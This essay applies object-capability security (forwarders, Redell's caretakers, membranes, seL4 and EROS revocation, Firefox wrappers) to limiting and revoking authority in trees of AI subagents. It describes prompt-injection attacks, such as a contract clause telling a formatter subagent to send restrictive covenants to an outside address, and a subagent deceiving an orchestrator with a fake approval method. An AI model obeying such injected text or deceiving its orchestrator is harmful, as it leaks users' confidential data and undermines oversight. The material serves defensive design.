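# Narrowing and revoking the authority of spawned AI subagents: caretakers, membranes and the Horton protocol

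## Capabilities, delegation and trees of spawned subagents

Object-capability security is an approach to access control in which a program can act on a resource, such as a file or a mailbox, only through an unforgeable reference to it. This reference, called a capability, both identifies the resource and grants permission to use it. The approach goes back to *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966), which described a design for computers shared by many people. Since then, mostly people who build operating systems and programming languages have worked on it. It now has a new application in AI agents, which start other agents to do parts of their work. Each new agent needs some authority to act.

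An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads its context and proposes a tool call, ordinary software executes the call, and the result goes back into the context. For larger jobs, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes, an orchestrator divides the task among subagents, which may delegate again. Authority therefore has to pass down a chain made up entirely of agents, with no person in it. The chain begins with a root grant, which is the authority that a user or organization gives the orchestrator.

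In a case that extends an example from *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a company's orchestrator has access to a store of contracts, a mailbox and a code repository. A user asks for a summary of one confidential contract. The orchestrator spawns a reviewer to go through the clauses, and the reviewer spawns a formatter to put the summary into Markdown. The formatter only has to take in text and return text. Whether it could also email the contract to a stranger depends on how the orchestrator and reviewer passed authority down to it.

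### References, and the four ways to get one

Dennis and Van Horn described a supervisor, the core of an operating system, that keeps a list of capabilities (a "C-list") for each computation. Each entry points to an object and specifies what the computation may do with it. For example, an entry may let the computation read a segment of memory, or execute the segment without reading it as data. A program refers to an object by its entry's number in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that isn't listed.

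*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) restated this design in terms of objects that send each other messages. In this version, a reference identifies an object, grants permission to use it and provides the means of reaching it, and no program can forge one. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) explains that a file's pathname can be forged, because any program can write down any string of characters.

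Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006) lists every way in which one object can come to hold a reference to another. For the formatter and the mailbox they are:

- Initial conditions: the formatter already held the reference at the moment where the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: the formatter created the mailbox, and at that moment is its only holder.
- Endowment: whoever created the formatter held a reference to the mailbox and built it in from the start.
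- Introduction: the formatter and the mailbox both exist, and a third object sends the formatter a message containing the reference. The sender must already hold a reference to the mailbox and another to the formatter.

The model has no fifth way for an object to get a reference, which is why its slogan is "only connectivity begets connectivity." Two groups of objects with no reference between them can never acquire one, because no object has access to both groups and could introduce them. If a few objects connect the groups, those few control everything that passes between them. An auditor can work out what might ever reach the mailbox by drawing the references as arrows on a graph and tracing them.

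To pass on a capability, the sender must hold a reference to the recipient, a condition that is easy to overlook. Miller points out that Butler Lampson's 1974 account of capabilities omitted it and that at least one real system, Cal-TSS, did not impose it. Without this condition, capabilities could not confine a program, because the program could pass what it held to anyone.

Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels from the model. One example is a program signaling to another through the timing of its work. Data is also a special case, because anyone who learns a number has it. If the formatter has read a clause, no later change to the graph can take that information back.

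### Permission and authority

A program's permissions are what it may do directly with the references it holds. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs that act for it, which depend on how those programs behave. Habitat Chronicles illustrates the difference with the Unix command `passwd`. An ordinary user has no permission to edit the system's password file but has the authority to change their own password, because they may run `passwd`, which does have that permission. The command's permissions would also let it delete the whole file, but the user has no authority to do that because `passwd` offers no way to request it.

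An agent's authority can also exceed its permissions when it works with other agents. A formatter with no reference to the mailbox has no permission to send mail. But if the reviewer mails any output from the formatter to whatever address that output mentions, the formatter still has the authority to send mail.

Miller sets out how far an analyst can pin this down. Write EA for the authority that programs will eventually have. EA depends on what every program along the way will do, and calculating it is intractable. One can calculate a bound, TA, from the shape of the graph alone, on the assumption that every program does everything it may. A tighter bound, BA, also uses what the analyst knows about the behavior of some of the programs. Then

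EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

If the pair "formatter, mailbox" is absent from TA or BA, it is also absent from EA, so both bounds are safe to rely on, though using TA means rejecting many arrangements that would have been fine. A list of current permissions is not safe in this way, because the formatter can have authority over the mailbox even when the pair is missing from the list.

Someone can justify the tighter bound for a conventional program by reading its code. This is much harder for a language model, because its next action depends on all the text in its context, some of which strangers wrote. It is safer to assume the agents will behave as badly as they can, and to use the tighter analysis only for small pieces of ordinary code between them.

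### Ambient authority

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes the `cp` program two strings. `cp` has to open the files itself, and because the user might name any file, it must be able to read and write everything the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and hands `cat` two open file descriptors. Those descriptors are all `cat` needs for this job, although an ordinary Unix machine still runs it with the user's full powers.

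`cp` relies on ambient authority, which is power a program has because of the account it runs under, without anyone having granted it for the task. An agent with a command line and the user's login has the same kind of authority but is far less predictable than `cp`. Existing systems can already pass file descriptors, so the remedy Miller and Shapiro propose is mostly to stop those systems from also granting access by account.

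### Spawning a subagent

In theory, spawning fits the capability model well. When the orchestrator creates the reviewer, it holds the only reference to the reviewer (parenthood) and chooses which references the reviewer starts with (endowment). Dennis and Van Horn described instructions for this in 1966, mainly so that programmers could test faulty code without risking their files. The instruction `create sphere` makes an "inferior" computation whose C-list, as Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* notes, starts empty. With `grant`, the superior copies a capability into that list, optionally with weaker access, but it cannot pass on anything that its own capabilities do not cover. `stop` suspends every process in the inferior, and `ungrant` erases an entry from the inferior's list.

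Narrowing and withdrawal were both possible from the beginning. But `ungrant` works on only one list. If the inferior had already granted the same capability to an inferior of its own, that copy would be in a different list.

Dennis and Van Horn also had `fork`, which starts a new process that shares its creator's C-list, and much present-day spawning looks more like `fork`. In conversation frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, which coordinate agents through dialogue and role prompts, an agent has no authority distinct from its prompt instructions, according to *L3M* (2026). Writing "do not send mail" in a formatter's prompt does not remove any of the formatter's capabilities. Some products do restrict subagents by default. *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that in the coding agent OpenCode, a child of the "Build" preset can no longer delegate but can still do ordinary file editing.

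A shared account gives the reviewer and the formatter the same ambient authority, whatever references the orchestrator picks. A shared disk connects siblings that nobody introduced, since one can write a file and the other can read it. Similarly, Miller and Shapiro exclude Java and Smalltalk from the model because global variables in those languages let objects interact outside the reference graph. A shared credential, such as an access token for the mailbox, is a string of text, so any agent that reads it can use it or copy it into a message. The logs then show one account, whichever agent acted. Habitat Chronicles describes the same problem with assistants who know their boss's password.

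### Five ways for authority to build up

The simplest case is full inheritance. The reviewer gets the orchestrator's access to the contract store, the mailbox and the repository, and the formatter gets the same access from the reviewer. No agent has more authority than the orchestrator, but an attacker who wants the mailbox can now target three agents instead of one, including a formatter that only needs to add headings. Tran-Truong and colleagues call the root cause "delegation without attenuation", where attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds. In their design, the formatter gets only two operations, transform and transmit, and can send the result only to the user as a reply. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists over-broad authority as a threat because an attacker who compromises a subagent that has it can do damage beyond that subagent's task.

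Subagents also accumulate authority when they keep access after a task ends. Many frameworks keep pending work in queues, so if the user cancels the summary, a formatter may still run afterwards with a token that opens the mailbox. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which somebody terminates the supervisor and its subagents keep running, invisible and ungoverned. Access can also accumulate across jobs. A formatter that is kept running while it handles a contract on Monday and release notes on Tuesday ends up with access to both.

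Authority can also pass between sibling subagents. Suppose the orchestrator also spawns a release writer and gives it access only to the repository. If the reviewer sends the release writer a reference to the contract store, the release writer can access both, a combination the orchestrator never intended. Under the capability rules, the reviewer can do this only if it has a reference to the release writer, which the orchestrator can decline to supply. But if the "reference" to the contract store is a token that an agent can write down, a shared scratchpad accidentally allows the same transfer.

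Dangerous combinations of capabilities are harder to spot, because each capability looks harmless on its own. An agent that can read the contract but tell nobody poses little danger, and neither does an agent that can post comments on a public repository but has seen nothing secret. An agent that can do both can publish the contract. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) accordingly treats permission to read a document and permission to transmit it as separate matters. Not every combination is dangerous. Habitat Chronicles, for example, imagines a phone that joins the camera, satellite positioning and clock into a single capability for taking signed, dated and located photographs. But a rule that checks each grant separately, and only for whether the parent held what the child receives, can approve every grant and still leave one agent able to both read the contract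 and publish it.

An agent with more authority may also act for one with less. Suppose the formatter, which has access only to its text, returns the summary with an added request that the reviewer forward the full contract to an outside address. If the reviewer complies, no agent has passed a reference to another, and all their permissions are unchanged.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

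A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had a license to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

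This was hard to patch. A check for that one filename would have missed the other sensitive files in the directory, and a ban on the directory would have blocked legitimate requests. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Capabilities remove the ambiguity because the compiler holds one reference for the statistics file and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who has no reference to the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

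Agents are usually confused by text they read. In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in that text. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a CV containing hidden text that tells a screening model to approve it. Developers can cure SQL injection, a comparable weakness in databases, by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent cure, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in line between instruction and data. The post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limits outside the model. One rule it passes on is that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges.

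In the contract case, the attack is a clause in the contract that tells the formatter to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address before doing anything else. The severity depends on the formatter's authority. Tran-Truong and colleagues distinguish a leak, if the formatter can reach that address; an amplification, if it can create a delegate with more tools than it has itself; and a replay, if its token still works after the user cancels.

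Separate references ended the compiler's confusion because its code fixed which reference served which purpose. But an agent that holds both a contract and a mailbox decides what to do with them based on what it has read. A hostile clause can still influence that decision, and capabilities can only limit which actions the agent can choose.

Trees of subagents raise two questions. Can the patterns of object-capability security stop authority from building up as it passes from orchestrator to reviewer to formatter? And can whoever granted that authority later withdraw it from every agent that holds it? Most of the patterns are small intermediaries, such as the caretaker, a forwarder that can be switched off, and the membrane, which wraps every reference that crosses it. The evidence for them differs in kind and strength. Some constructions are supported only by an argument from the model, which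 is only as good as its assumption that nothing bypasses the references. Machine checking can cover every case within a formal description, but the description may leave out, for example, a disk the agents share. Theorems about delegation show what a given set of rules for grants implies. Attack experiments record what particular agents did under particular attacks, and measurements of shipped software show how much of this protection users have today.

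## Forwarders and caretakers: narrowing and withdrawing one reference

A plain capability lets its holder do everything the object allows, indefinitely. If the orchestrator sends the reviewer its own reference to the contract, the reviewer can read, overwrite and share the contract, and the object-capability model has no operation that takes the reference back. To grant less, the orchestrator has to send a reference to a forwarder instead, a small object that passes messages on to the contract. The forwarder's code determines which messages get through and for how long.

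From here on, the contract is an object with three operations, `read`, `write` and `share`, and the formatter fetches the clauses itself instead of receiving them from the reviewer.

### Letting only "read" through

An attenuating forwarder holds a reference to its target and passes on only some operations. A forwarder for reading takes a few lines:

```
make_reader(target):
    return a new object that handles (operation, arguments) so:
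        if operation is "read":  return target.read(arguments)
        otherwise:               fail with "not allowed"
```

The orchestrator calls `make_reader(contract)` and gives the result to the reviewer. The reviewer now has a reference to the reader but not to the contract. The reader holds a reference to the contract in its private state, and the reviewer could get it only if the reader sent it, which the reader's code never does. If a hostile clause causes the reviewer to try to overwrite the contract, the reviewer sends a `write` message and the reader rejects it.

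This protection depends on those few lines of code and on the reviewer having no other route to the contract, not on how the language model behaves. The reader restricts nothing if the reviewer runs under an account that can open the contract file by its pathname.

The same pattern can be used on ordinary operating systems. Miller and Shapiro point out that on Unix, the forwarder can be a process that reads requests from a socket and carries out the acceptable ones with its maker's permissions.

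### Redell's caretaker

The reader has no off switch, and the standard way to add one is the caretaker. Capability programmers trace it to Redell's (1974) thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*. Miller's simplified version has three parts: a forwarder, a variable that records whether forwarding is on, and a gate that changes the variable.

```
make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true
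    caretaker = a new object that handles (operation, arguments) so:
        if enabled:  return target.operation(arguments)
        otherwise:   fail with "disabled"
    gate = a new object with two operations:
        disable():  enabled = false
        enable():   enabled = true
    return caretaker, gate
```

The maker hands out the caretaker and keeps the gate. Both objects share the variable `enabled`, so a call to `gate.disable()` stops the caretaker at once for everyone who holds a reference to it. The client has no reference to the gate, so it can't switch the caretaker back on.

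The caretaker forwards any operation by name and needs no description of its target, so one definition serves for contracts, mailboxes and repositories. The two patterns also combine in one line, because a forwarder can have another forwarder as its target:

```
K1, gate1 = make_caretaker(make_reader(contract))
```

A message sent to K1 reaches the contract only if the gate is on and the operation is `read`. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* uses the same pair in an example where an architect shares a file of blueprints with a builder. The builder can read the file but can't overwrite it, and the architect cuts off the access when the job is done.

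Miller and Shapiro's version differs only in its switch, which replaces the reference to the target with null and so makes the revocation final. Miller's flag allows the maker to suspend access, for example while a user checks something odd, and then restore it. Redell also considered an "unrevoke" operation and thought it could be quite useful, since the maker would not have to hand out every reference again. But the system could then no longer clear away revoked entries automatically, because somebody might want them back.

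Redell had reservations about caretakers, though the pattern is named after him. The thesis calls them a standard "escape hatch" in existing systems and then raises objections. Every access requires an extra call into another protected program, which is a lot of overhead for reading one word of memory. The client also gets a reference to a program instead of, say, the memory segment it expected, and has to use it differently. And a single caretaker that serves several clients with different rights must tell its callers apart, so it has to reimplement the protection system it runs on. Redell's answer to this last problem was to make a separate caretaker for each set of rights, and an orchestrator should likewise make one for each subagent.

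The thesis also describes a way to revoke access automatically. When one program calls another, it marks which of the references it is passing should last only for the call. The system stores what it needs to revoke them next to the return address, and revokes them when the called program returns. If subagents worked this way, the formatter's access would end when it delivered the summary. This would remove most of the access that subagents keep after finishing a task, but a formatter that never returned would keep its access until somebody used the gate.

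### The claim that capability systems cannot revoke

Redell's thesis described the caretaker in 1974, and the kernel of Hydra, an operating system from Carnegie Mellon, had its own revocation mechanisms, which Cohen and Jefferson describe in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*. A belief nevertheless took hold that capability systems could not revoke access at all. Chander, Mitchell and Dean (2001) wrote in *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control* that where capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible."

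Miller and Shapiro replied that the claim comes from looking only at permissions. Suppose the orchestrator turns off K1. The reviewer never had permission to use the contract, only permission to use K1, which it still has, so the graph of references is the same as before. But the reviewer's authority has changed, because messages to K1 no longer affect the contract.

The graph alone can't rule out that K1 will hand the contract to the reviewer. The tighter bound, BA, excludes this because it takes K1's code into account. A few lines of trusted code can therefore enforce a limit on a reviewer whose behavior nobody can predict.

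Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, concede that the belief that capabilities can't be revoked has some truth. Nobody can remove a capability from a holder who wants to keep it, so a caretaker makes it useless instead. They also identify a model in which capabilities are like door keys and revocation is impossible. People can copy keys and give them to anyone, but a door can't hold keys of its own, so nobody can build a door that leads to another door and can be bricked up later. They argue that Chander and colleagues formalized this model, while nearly all working capability systems let any object stand in for any other.

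An access token is a key in this sense, so if the orchestrator gives the reviewer the mailbox token, only the mail provider can cancel it. To use a caretaker, the orchestrator has to keep the token inside the forwarder and give the reviewer only a reference to the forwarder.

Gutmann (2015) objected to the rebuttal in a mailing-list thread named after the paper, arguing that anyone can "demolish" myths with well-chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quotes in the same thread, thought it was cheating a little to answer complaints about capabilities with extensions to the capability model. Leichter's objection seems weak for revocation, since Miller and Shapiro build the caretaker using only what Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design already offered. Gutmann's is stronger, because showing that a construction works on paper is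 little evidence that people will use it. However, Miller and colleagues name CAP-III, KeyKOS and EROS as systems that did.

One drawback of caretakers is that access lists become less informative as the orchestrator delegates through more of them. Miller and Shapiro cite a 1984 proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. With caretakers in place, a list for the contract would include the orchestrator and the reader but leave out the reviewer and the formatter, who reach the contract indirectly.

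### A chain of two caretakers

The reviewer can use the same pattern when it spawns the formatter. It makes a second caretaker whose target is K1:

```
K2, gate2 = make_caretaker(K1)
```

The formatter gets K2. Its `read` message passes through K2, K1 and the reader to the contract, and the clause comes back the same way. The orchestrator holds `gate1` and the reviewer holds `gate2`.

| What happens | Reviewer's access | Formatter's access |
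|---|---|---|
| The reviewer turns off K2 | Continues | Ends |
| The orchestrator turns off K1 | Ends | Ends |
| The orchestrator turns K1 on again | Returns | Returns if K2 is on |
| The reviewer leaks K1 to the formatter, then turns off K2 | Continues | Continues through K1 |
| The reviewer leaks K1, then the orchestrator turns off K1 | Ends | Ends |

The effect of a chain is easy to state exactly. Let R₁ be the set of operations that K1 lets through, including the effect of the reader behind it, and let R₂ be the set that K2 lets through. The formatter can perform an operation through K2 only if both gates are on and the operation belongs to

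R₁ ∩ R₂.

For a chain of n caretakers, the set is R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, which can't be larger than R₁. If a reviewer tries to let the formatter write, `write` still fails further along. Redell reached the same result for chains of indirect capabilities, where the holder gets the intersection of the privileges along the chain and every distributor on it can revoke independently. So authority over one object can't grow as it passes down a chain of forwarders, but this doesn't prevent dangerous combinations of authority over different objects, such as K2 together with a reference to a public repository.

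A leak of K1 weakens the reviewer's control more than the orchestrator's. Once the formatter has K1, it can bypass `gate2` and any extra filtering the reviewer put into K2. But it still has no access beyond what K1 allows, and `gate1` still works. Miller and colleagues likewise note that, with any onward delegation, turning off a forwarder stops everyone who has received it, including people its maker has never heard of.

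The orchestrator can't stop the formatter and leave the reviewer running. The reviewer made K2 and kept its gate, so the orchestrator can't turn K2 off. Turning off K1 would stop both agents, because K1 receives the same `read` message whether the reviewer sent it directly or K2 forwarded it, and a message in this model doesn't identify its sender.

There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. The reviewer could pass `gate2` up to the orchestrator. Redell discusses a similar arrangement, in which the owner of a rented object gives a collection agency the power to cut off a tenant and can later take that power away from the agency. Passing up `gate2` only works if the reviewer is honest, since a reviewer that has leaked K1 can hand over `gate2` and lose nothing. The orchestrator could also make a separate caretaker for the formatter, but it would then have to know about every subagent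 and take part in every delegation. Or it could turn off K1 and send the reviewer a replacement, but a compromised reviewer might pass that on too.

Forbidding the reviewer to delegate would not keep the text from the formatter, because a reviewer with access can always act as a proxy, reading clauses on the formatter's behalf and sending it the text. In the mailing-list thread *Access control use cases*, Karp (2025) calls the desire to block re-delegation "almost universal". Jonathan Shapiro replied that proxies were the more realistic way round such a ban, and Miller added that languages such as E, the one in his dissertation, build proxies automatically. Karp also recalled that virtually all managers at HP shared their login passwords with their assistants, although this was a firing offence, because they could not get their work done otherwise. A ban tends to hide delegation, whereas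 K2 at least gives an honest reviewer a way to switch off the access it has delegated.

Shapiro and Karp disagreed about whether a revocation should reach everyone further down the chain of delegation. Shapiro said this is rarely what people want. When a company fires someone, it wants to end that person's access but may want to keep what they set up for others. Karp worried about sock puppets, because someone who has delegated access to identities they control keeps it unless revocation follows the whole chain. A reviewer subagent that has finished its work is like the fired employee, but a hijacked reviewer can spawn as many formatters as its platform allows, so Karp's rule is safer in that case.

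### What gets past a caretaker

The caretaker checks incoming messages but returns the answers unchanged. Suppose the contract has an annex, and `read("annex")` returns a reference to it. The reader lets the request through because it is a `read`. The reviewer then holds a raw reference to the annex, including `write` and `share`, and `gate1` has no effect on it. If the annex offers a link back to the main contract, the reviewer can bypass K1 altogether. Miller says that a caretaker is safe only when its maker can rely on the target not to give clients direct access to itself. Otherwise, the maker needs a membrane, which also wraps returned references.

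Even a membrane can't take back text that the reviewer has already read. Miller's code passes data through unwrapped because it is "irrevocable knowledge", and Redell notes that revocation can't undo what somebody did with a capability while it worked. A caretaker therefore protects the contract well against changes and future reads, but protects its secrets much less well, since an attacker may need to read it only once. For secrets, it matters more to limit which clauses the formatter can read and where it can send them.

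Each caretaker also adds a hop, which causes some delay. Hardware and kernels can hide much of it. Miller and colleagues report that KeyKOS and EROS cache the result of following a chain, an optimization Karger had suggested. For agents, a hop within one machine adds little delay compared with the seconds a language model may take to choose its next step.

Uptime is a bigger concern. If K2 runs inside the reviewer's process and the reviewer exits first, the formatter loses access to the contract halfway through its work. This failure is at least safe, since a stopped caretaker forwards nothing. Shapiro described a similar dependence in OKL4, a kernel whose developers had removed the `grant` operation and left only a revocable way of sharing. There, the program that shares something has to outlive the program that receives it. Shapiro added that it is "essentially impossible" to write an application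 that recovers from unexpected revocation, especially of memory. Karp thought this sounded like an artifact of that kernel. Agents should cope better than a program whose memory disappears, because a refused tool call returns an error that they can report. Timing is also a problem, since a message that K1 forwarded just before the orchestrator turned it off may still take effect.

### Revocation by the kernel

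Redell concluded that revocation belonged in the lowest layer of the system, where it would probably be easier to use, harder to misuse and easier to speed up. If revocation were left to users, they could accidentally link a chain of indirect capabilities into a circle and send the system into an endless loop. In the thesis's final design, the capabilities for an object form a family tree. An ordinary copy shares the original's place in the tree, while a separate operation, `son`, makes a dependent capability one level down. Revoking privileges at any place in the tree also removes them from everything below it.

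The holder therefore has to decide, when passing on a capability, whether it might want the capability back. Redell advised making a capability revocable whenever there was any doubt about the recipient, reasoning that any reason to restrict it is also a reason to make it revocable. That is a sensible default for subagents too.

KeyKOS and its successor EROS kept the forwarder but moved it into the kernel. *Wrapper design patterns* (Shapiro, 2005) describes the EROS version. A wrapper is a kernel object that contains a capability for a server. When a client uses the wrapper, the kernel forwards the message to the server and can attach data identifying which of the server's objects the client means. The client can't see what the wrapper contains. For example, a single process implements all of the system's space banks, which manage storage, and gives out each bank as a separate wrapper, so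 it can destroy one bank without affecting the others.

Each separately revocable object needs at least one wrapper. EROS wrappers also could not be nested when Shapiro wrote, although earlier implementations had allowed nesting to a limited depth. If K2 forwarded to K1, the two could not both be wrappers, so the reviewer would need to run an ordinary program for one of them.

Shapiro looked for other uses of wrappers and was surprised to find almost none, apart from handling memory faults. Selective revocation turned out to be "a VERY rare operation". This is some of the best evidence of how revocation is used in practice, and it suggests that a carefully built system can manage with little of it. But most EROS components were long-lived services with fixed jobs. An orchestrator that spawns a subagent to format one summary has a reason to withdraw access every time a task ends.

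The manual of seL4, another capability-based kernel, describes a capability derivation tree, which records how capabilities were derived from one another. The kernel's revoke operation takes one capability and deletes every capability derived from it, while the caller keeps the original. Unlike a caretaker, revoke removes the recipients' capabilities, adds no hop to each message and needs no forwarder to stay running. It has no `enable`, so the orchestrator has to hand out new capabilities to restore access.

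seL4's support for chains of delegation is more limited than the word "tree" suggests. A question on the seL4 mailing list, *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, describes the orchestrator's situation: A passes a capability to B, B passes it to C, and B should be able to revoke C's copy without affecting anything else that came from A. The question quotes version 1.3 of the manual, under which ordinary original capabilities have only one level of derived capabilities, and further copies become siblings. Under that rule, the orchestrator can delete the reviewer's and the formatter's capabilities together, but the reviewer can't revoke the formatter's, because the kernel records both as children of the orchestrator's original. The reviewer would need its own forwarder to revoke the formatter's access.

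A kernel also controls access only on the machine it runs on. If the contract store is a remote service, seL4 can delete a subagent's capability to contact the program that holds the access token, but it can't cancel a token the subagent has already read.

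## Membranes: applying a restriction to everything passed through

A caretaker returns its target's answers unwrapped, which is how the reviewer could get a plain reference to the annex through K1. Van Cutsem and Miller (2010) point out in *Proxies* that if the target has any method that returns the target itself, the client can get past the caretaker with a single call to that method.

A membrane closes this leak by also wrapping the answers, the answers to messages sent to those answers, and so on. It wraps every reference that crosses it in either direction, and one switch turns off all the wrappers. Miller's dissertation contains the best-known version, which fits on one page. Miller coined the name but, in a comment on ezyang's *What is a membrane?*, traces the idea to a 1989 report on KeySAFE, a security design for the KeyKOS operating system.

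### The algorithm

A membrane has two sides. Here the inside is the orchestrator's side, where the contract is, and the outside is the reviewer's.

```
make_membrane(root, allowed):
    enabled = true
    wrappers  = a table for each side: real object -> its wrapper on that side
    originals = a table for each side: wrapper on that side -> real object

    cross(value, to):
        from = the side opposite "to"
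        if value is plain data:          return value
        if value is in originals[from]:  return originals[from][value]
        if value is in wrappers[to]:     return wrappers[to][value]
        w = a new object that handles (operation, arguments) so:
            if not enabled:  fail with "revoked"
            if "to" is outside and operation is not in allowed:
                             fail with "not allowed"
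            sent   = cross(each argument, from)
            result = value.operation(sent)
            return cross(result, to)
        wrappers[to][value] = w
        originals[to][w]    = value
        return w

    gate = a new object with two operations:
        disable():  enabled = false
        enable():   enabled = true
    return cross(root, outside), gate
```

The function `cross` handles everything that passes through the membrane. It takes a value and the side the value is about to enter, and it returns plain data unchanged. If a wrapper is going back to the side its original came from, `cross` replaces it with the original. An object that has crossed before gets its existing wrapper, and anything else gets a new one. Errors must go through `cross` just as results do, because they can also carry references.

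The orchestrator now runs `C1, gate1 = make_membrane(contract, {read})` and gives the reviewer C1 instead of K1. Suppose the reviewer calls `C1.read("annex", log)`, where `log` is one of the reviewer's own objects and the contract reports progress to it.

1. C1 checks that the switch is on and that `read` is on the list.
2. The word "annex" is data, so it passes unchanged. `log` belongs to the reviewer, so the membrane makes a wrapper for it, L1, and the contract receives L1.
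3. The contract carries out the `read` and returns a reference to the annex.
4. The annex has never crossed before. The membrane makes a wrapper for it, A1, records the pair in its tables and returns A1 to the reviewer.

The reviewer can now read the annex through A1, but `A1.write` fails. If the annex links back to the main contract, following the link gives the reviewer C1, which it already had. If the reviewer passes A1 back as an argument, for example to ask which clause cites the annex, the contract receives the real annex and can recognize it. When the orchestrator calls `gate1.disable()`, C1, A1 and L1 all stop working, even if the orchestrator never knew that A1 existed.

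The wrapper around `log` closes another leak. If the contract had the reviewer's real `log` and reported progress by sending it a reference to the current clause, the clause would arrive unwrapped. L1 wraps the clause on the way out.

The list of allowed operations has to be in the membrane itself, because a separate reader behind it would restrict only the contract. A membrane around `make_reader(contract)` would wrap the annex and make it revocable, but the reviewer could still write to the annex. Miller's version has only the revocation switch, with no list of allowed operations. Miller also describes something similar to the read-only membrane in the KeyKOS and EROS kernels, which have read-only capabilities where anything reached through them is read-only too. The holder can observe changes that others make but can't use the capability to cause any.

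Miller's code also has no tables, so a reference that comes back gets a second wrapper around the first. Miller considers this version secure but not yet efficient enough for practical use. Van Cutsem and Miller explain that it also breaks ordinary programs, because an object that crosses twice arrives as two different objects. On the blog tvcutsem, Van Cutsem describes a script that registers a function to run on every mouse click and later asks the page to remove it. The page can find the function only if the membrane presents the same wrapper both times. The tables need weak references, which don't keep an object in memory after the rest of the program has finished with it. JavaScript had none in 2010, and Van Cutsem and Miller pointed to a proposal to add them.

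### JavaScript proxies and the promises they must keep

Van Cutsem and Miller proposed adding proxies to JavaScript so that programmers could write one wrapper that works for any object. A proxy has no behavior of its own. When a program reads, assigns or deletes one of its properties, or lists them all, the language calls a matching function on a separate handler object. The 2010 design has 12 such functions, and a membrane that left the check out of one would leak. Van Cutsem and Miller avoided writing the same check 12 times by making the handler itself a proxy, so that every operation arrives at a single function.

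By design, a handler can't control some operations. For example, it can't influence the test of whether two references are identical, because programs rely on that test always giving the same answer. A membrane therefore needs its tables, since its handlers can't make two different wrappers test as identical.

Frozen objects cause a harder problem. Once a JavaScript program freezes an object, its properties never change, and other code may rely on that. In the 2010 design, a handler that received a request to freeze its proxy could either refuse or supply a final description of the properties. If it supplied one, the language stopped calling the handler. Text in a membrane's frozen wrapper therefore remains readable after revocation, but references stored there stop working because they are wrappers themselves.

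*Trustworthy Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2013) replaced this with a design that lets a proxy stand in for an object with such guarantees while the language still enforces them. This design became the basis of proxies in the JavaScript standard. The language now checks a handler's results against a target object. If the contract were frozen and its `annex` property pointed to the annex, a proxy with the contract as its target would have to return the real annex or fail. A membrane can avoid this by giving the proxy a dummy target that stores wrapped versions of the properties, as described in a thread on the standard's mailing list, *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf*. The dummy target also hides an object's prototype, the object from which it inherits, which could otherwise be used to bypass the membrane.

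Van Cutsem and Miller measured how much a wrapper slows operations in an early, unoptimized version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. Reading a property took 0.73 microseconds through a forwarding proxy and 0.39 without one. Listing all of an object's properties took about two and a half times as long, and every other operation they timed took less than twice as long. Objects without proxies ran at practically the same speed as before. A membrane would be slower than the plain forwarder they tested because it also has to look things up in its tables. The delay hardly matters for agents, as with caretakers.

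Implementing a membrane correctly is the bigger problem. Van Cutsem warns in a blog post that membranes are hard to implement and in practice work best when they filter or block what crosses them instead of altering it. An off switch and a list of allowed operations both fit that advice.

### Membranes in Firefox

A browser has much the same problem as an orchestrator. It runs scripts from sites that don't trust one another, next to its own scripts, which have full control of the user's computer. Mozilla's *Script Security* explains how Firefox separates them. Each window and each of the browser's own script environments gets a separate region of memory, called a compartment. When code in one compartment tries to use an object in another, it gets a wrapper, and the kind of wrapper depends on how the two are related:

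- Two pages from the same site get transparent wrappers, which let everything through.
- Pages from different sites get wrappers that block everything except a few properties of windows and addresses.
- A web page that tries to use one of the browser's own objects gets a wrapper that blocks everything.
- The browser's own code gets an "Xray" wrapper for a page's objects, which shows them as the browser originally made them.

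Each wrapper belongs to one pair of compartments, so it doesn't need to identify its caller. This avoids the problem Redell raised about a caretaker that serves several clients with different rights. Objects in the same compartment call each other directly, so the membrane doesn't slow those calls.

Xray wrappers protect more privileged code from less privileged code. Mozilla's *Xray Vision* gives the example of `window.confirm()`, which asks the user to click "OK" or "Cancel". A page can replace it with a function that always returns "true", and browser code that relied on the answer would proceed as if the user had agreed. A subagent could deceive an orchestrator in the same way by returning an object with a method such as `user_approved()`. An ordinary membrane would wrap that object but still pass on its false answer.

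Van Cutsem credits the design with helping to mitigate several serious security bugs in Firefox, but the wrappers have also had bugs. Vulners' *RH:CVE 2023 37202* quotes Mozilla's advisory on a 2023 flaw in which a wrapper around a scripted proxy could cause objects from other compartments to enter the main one. The browser could then use memory it had already released. Vulners lists the severity as 8.8 out of 10. Firefox is good evidence that membranes can work at scale, and that attackers can target the wrapping code.

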